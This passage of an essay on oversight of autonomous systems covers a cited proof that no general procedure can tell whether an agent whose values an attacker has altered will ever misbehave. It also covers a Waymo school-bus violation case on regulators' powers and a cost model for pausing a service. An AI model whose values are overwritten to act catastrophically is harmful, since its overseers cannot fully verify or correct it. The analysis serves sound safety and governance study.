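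An attacker might also overwrite the agent's values. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that does something catastrophic only if a particular program eventually stops. A procedure that could clear or reject every such agent would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Checking is feasible over a fixed number of steps. A regulator could therefore approve an agent for a limited period and test it again before renewal, although clean test runs would not rule out rare failures. Nayebi also notes that current measures of honesty and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, but that agents working for hours with many tools will need better data.

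### Who may order a change, and who pays

In the Waymo case, different organisations held the evidence, the legal power and the means to change the cars. The Austin district had the video but couldn't stop the service. It issued $300 tickets, so 19 would total $5,700. NHTSA could demand information and press for another recall if it found the remedy inadequate. Four days after the district's demand, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped, or planned to stop, operating at school times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations, which companies don't have to follow. Only Waymo could change the software, and it updated the whole fleet in 12 days.

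The largest penalties in NHTSA's information request are for failing to answer it. They run up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would take 5,000 days to reach that maximum. These penalties give Waymo a strong reason to supply records, but they don't apply to passing a bus. A local authority that can issue only small tickets and a national one that relies mainly on recalls have few responses between them, which is the problem that requisite variety describes. The power to suspend driverless cars on certain streets for a few hours a day would fill much of that gap.

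The operator usually has the best evidence of whether a correction worked and the most to lose from finding that it didn't. Bus cameras are valuable because they don't depend on Waymo. Outside review can help even before the reviewers have looked at anything. For example, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic discovered the transcripts its first search had missed.

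The parties can also disagree honestly about a pause because they pay for different mistakes. Suppose suspending the cars at school times costs 6 units a week in lost business and inconvenience. If the fix has failed, the suspension prevents 15 units of expected harm a week. With probability $p$ that the fix has failed, a regulator that counts everyone's losses should suspend the service when

$$15\,p > 6, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 40\%.$$

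A company that pays the full cost of a pause but bears only a tenth of the harm would save at most 1.5 units by pausing, so it would refuse even if it knew that the fix had failed. A school district that pays nothing for the pause would demand one on the slightest suspicion. The pause's cost of 6 units should also include any harm to people who switch to more dangerous transport. This harm could be substantial if human drivers took over Waymo's trips, since Waymo reports 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

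A narrow suspension does less harm if the decision proves wrong. A ban near bus stops at school times, for example, would prevent most of the harm and leave most trips unaffected. The operator and the regulator could also agree in advance who pays for a pause. The operator might pay if the pause follows a confirmed violation after it has declared a fault fixed, while the public authority might compensate the operator for any pause that proves unnecessary. This would discourage the operator from declaring a fix too early and the authority from suspending the service on weak evidence.
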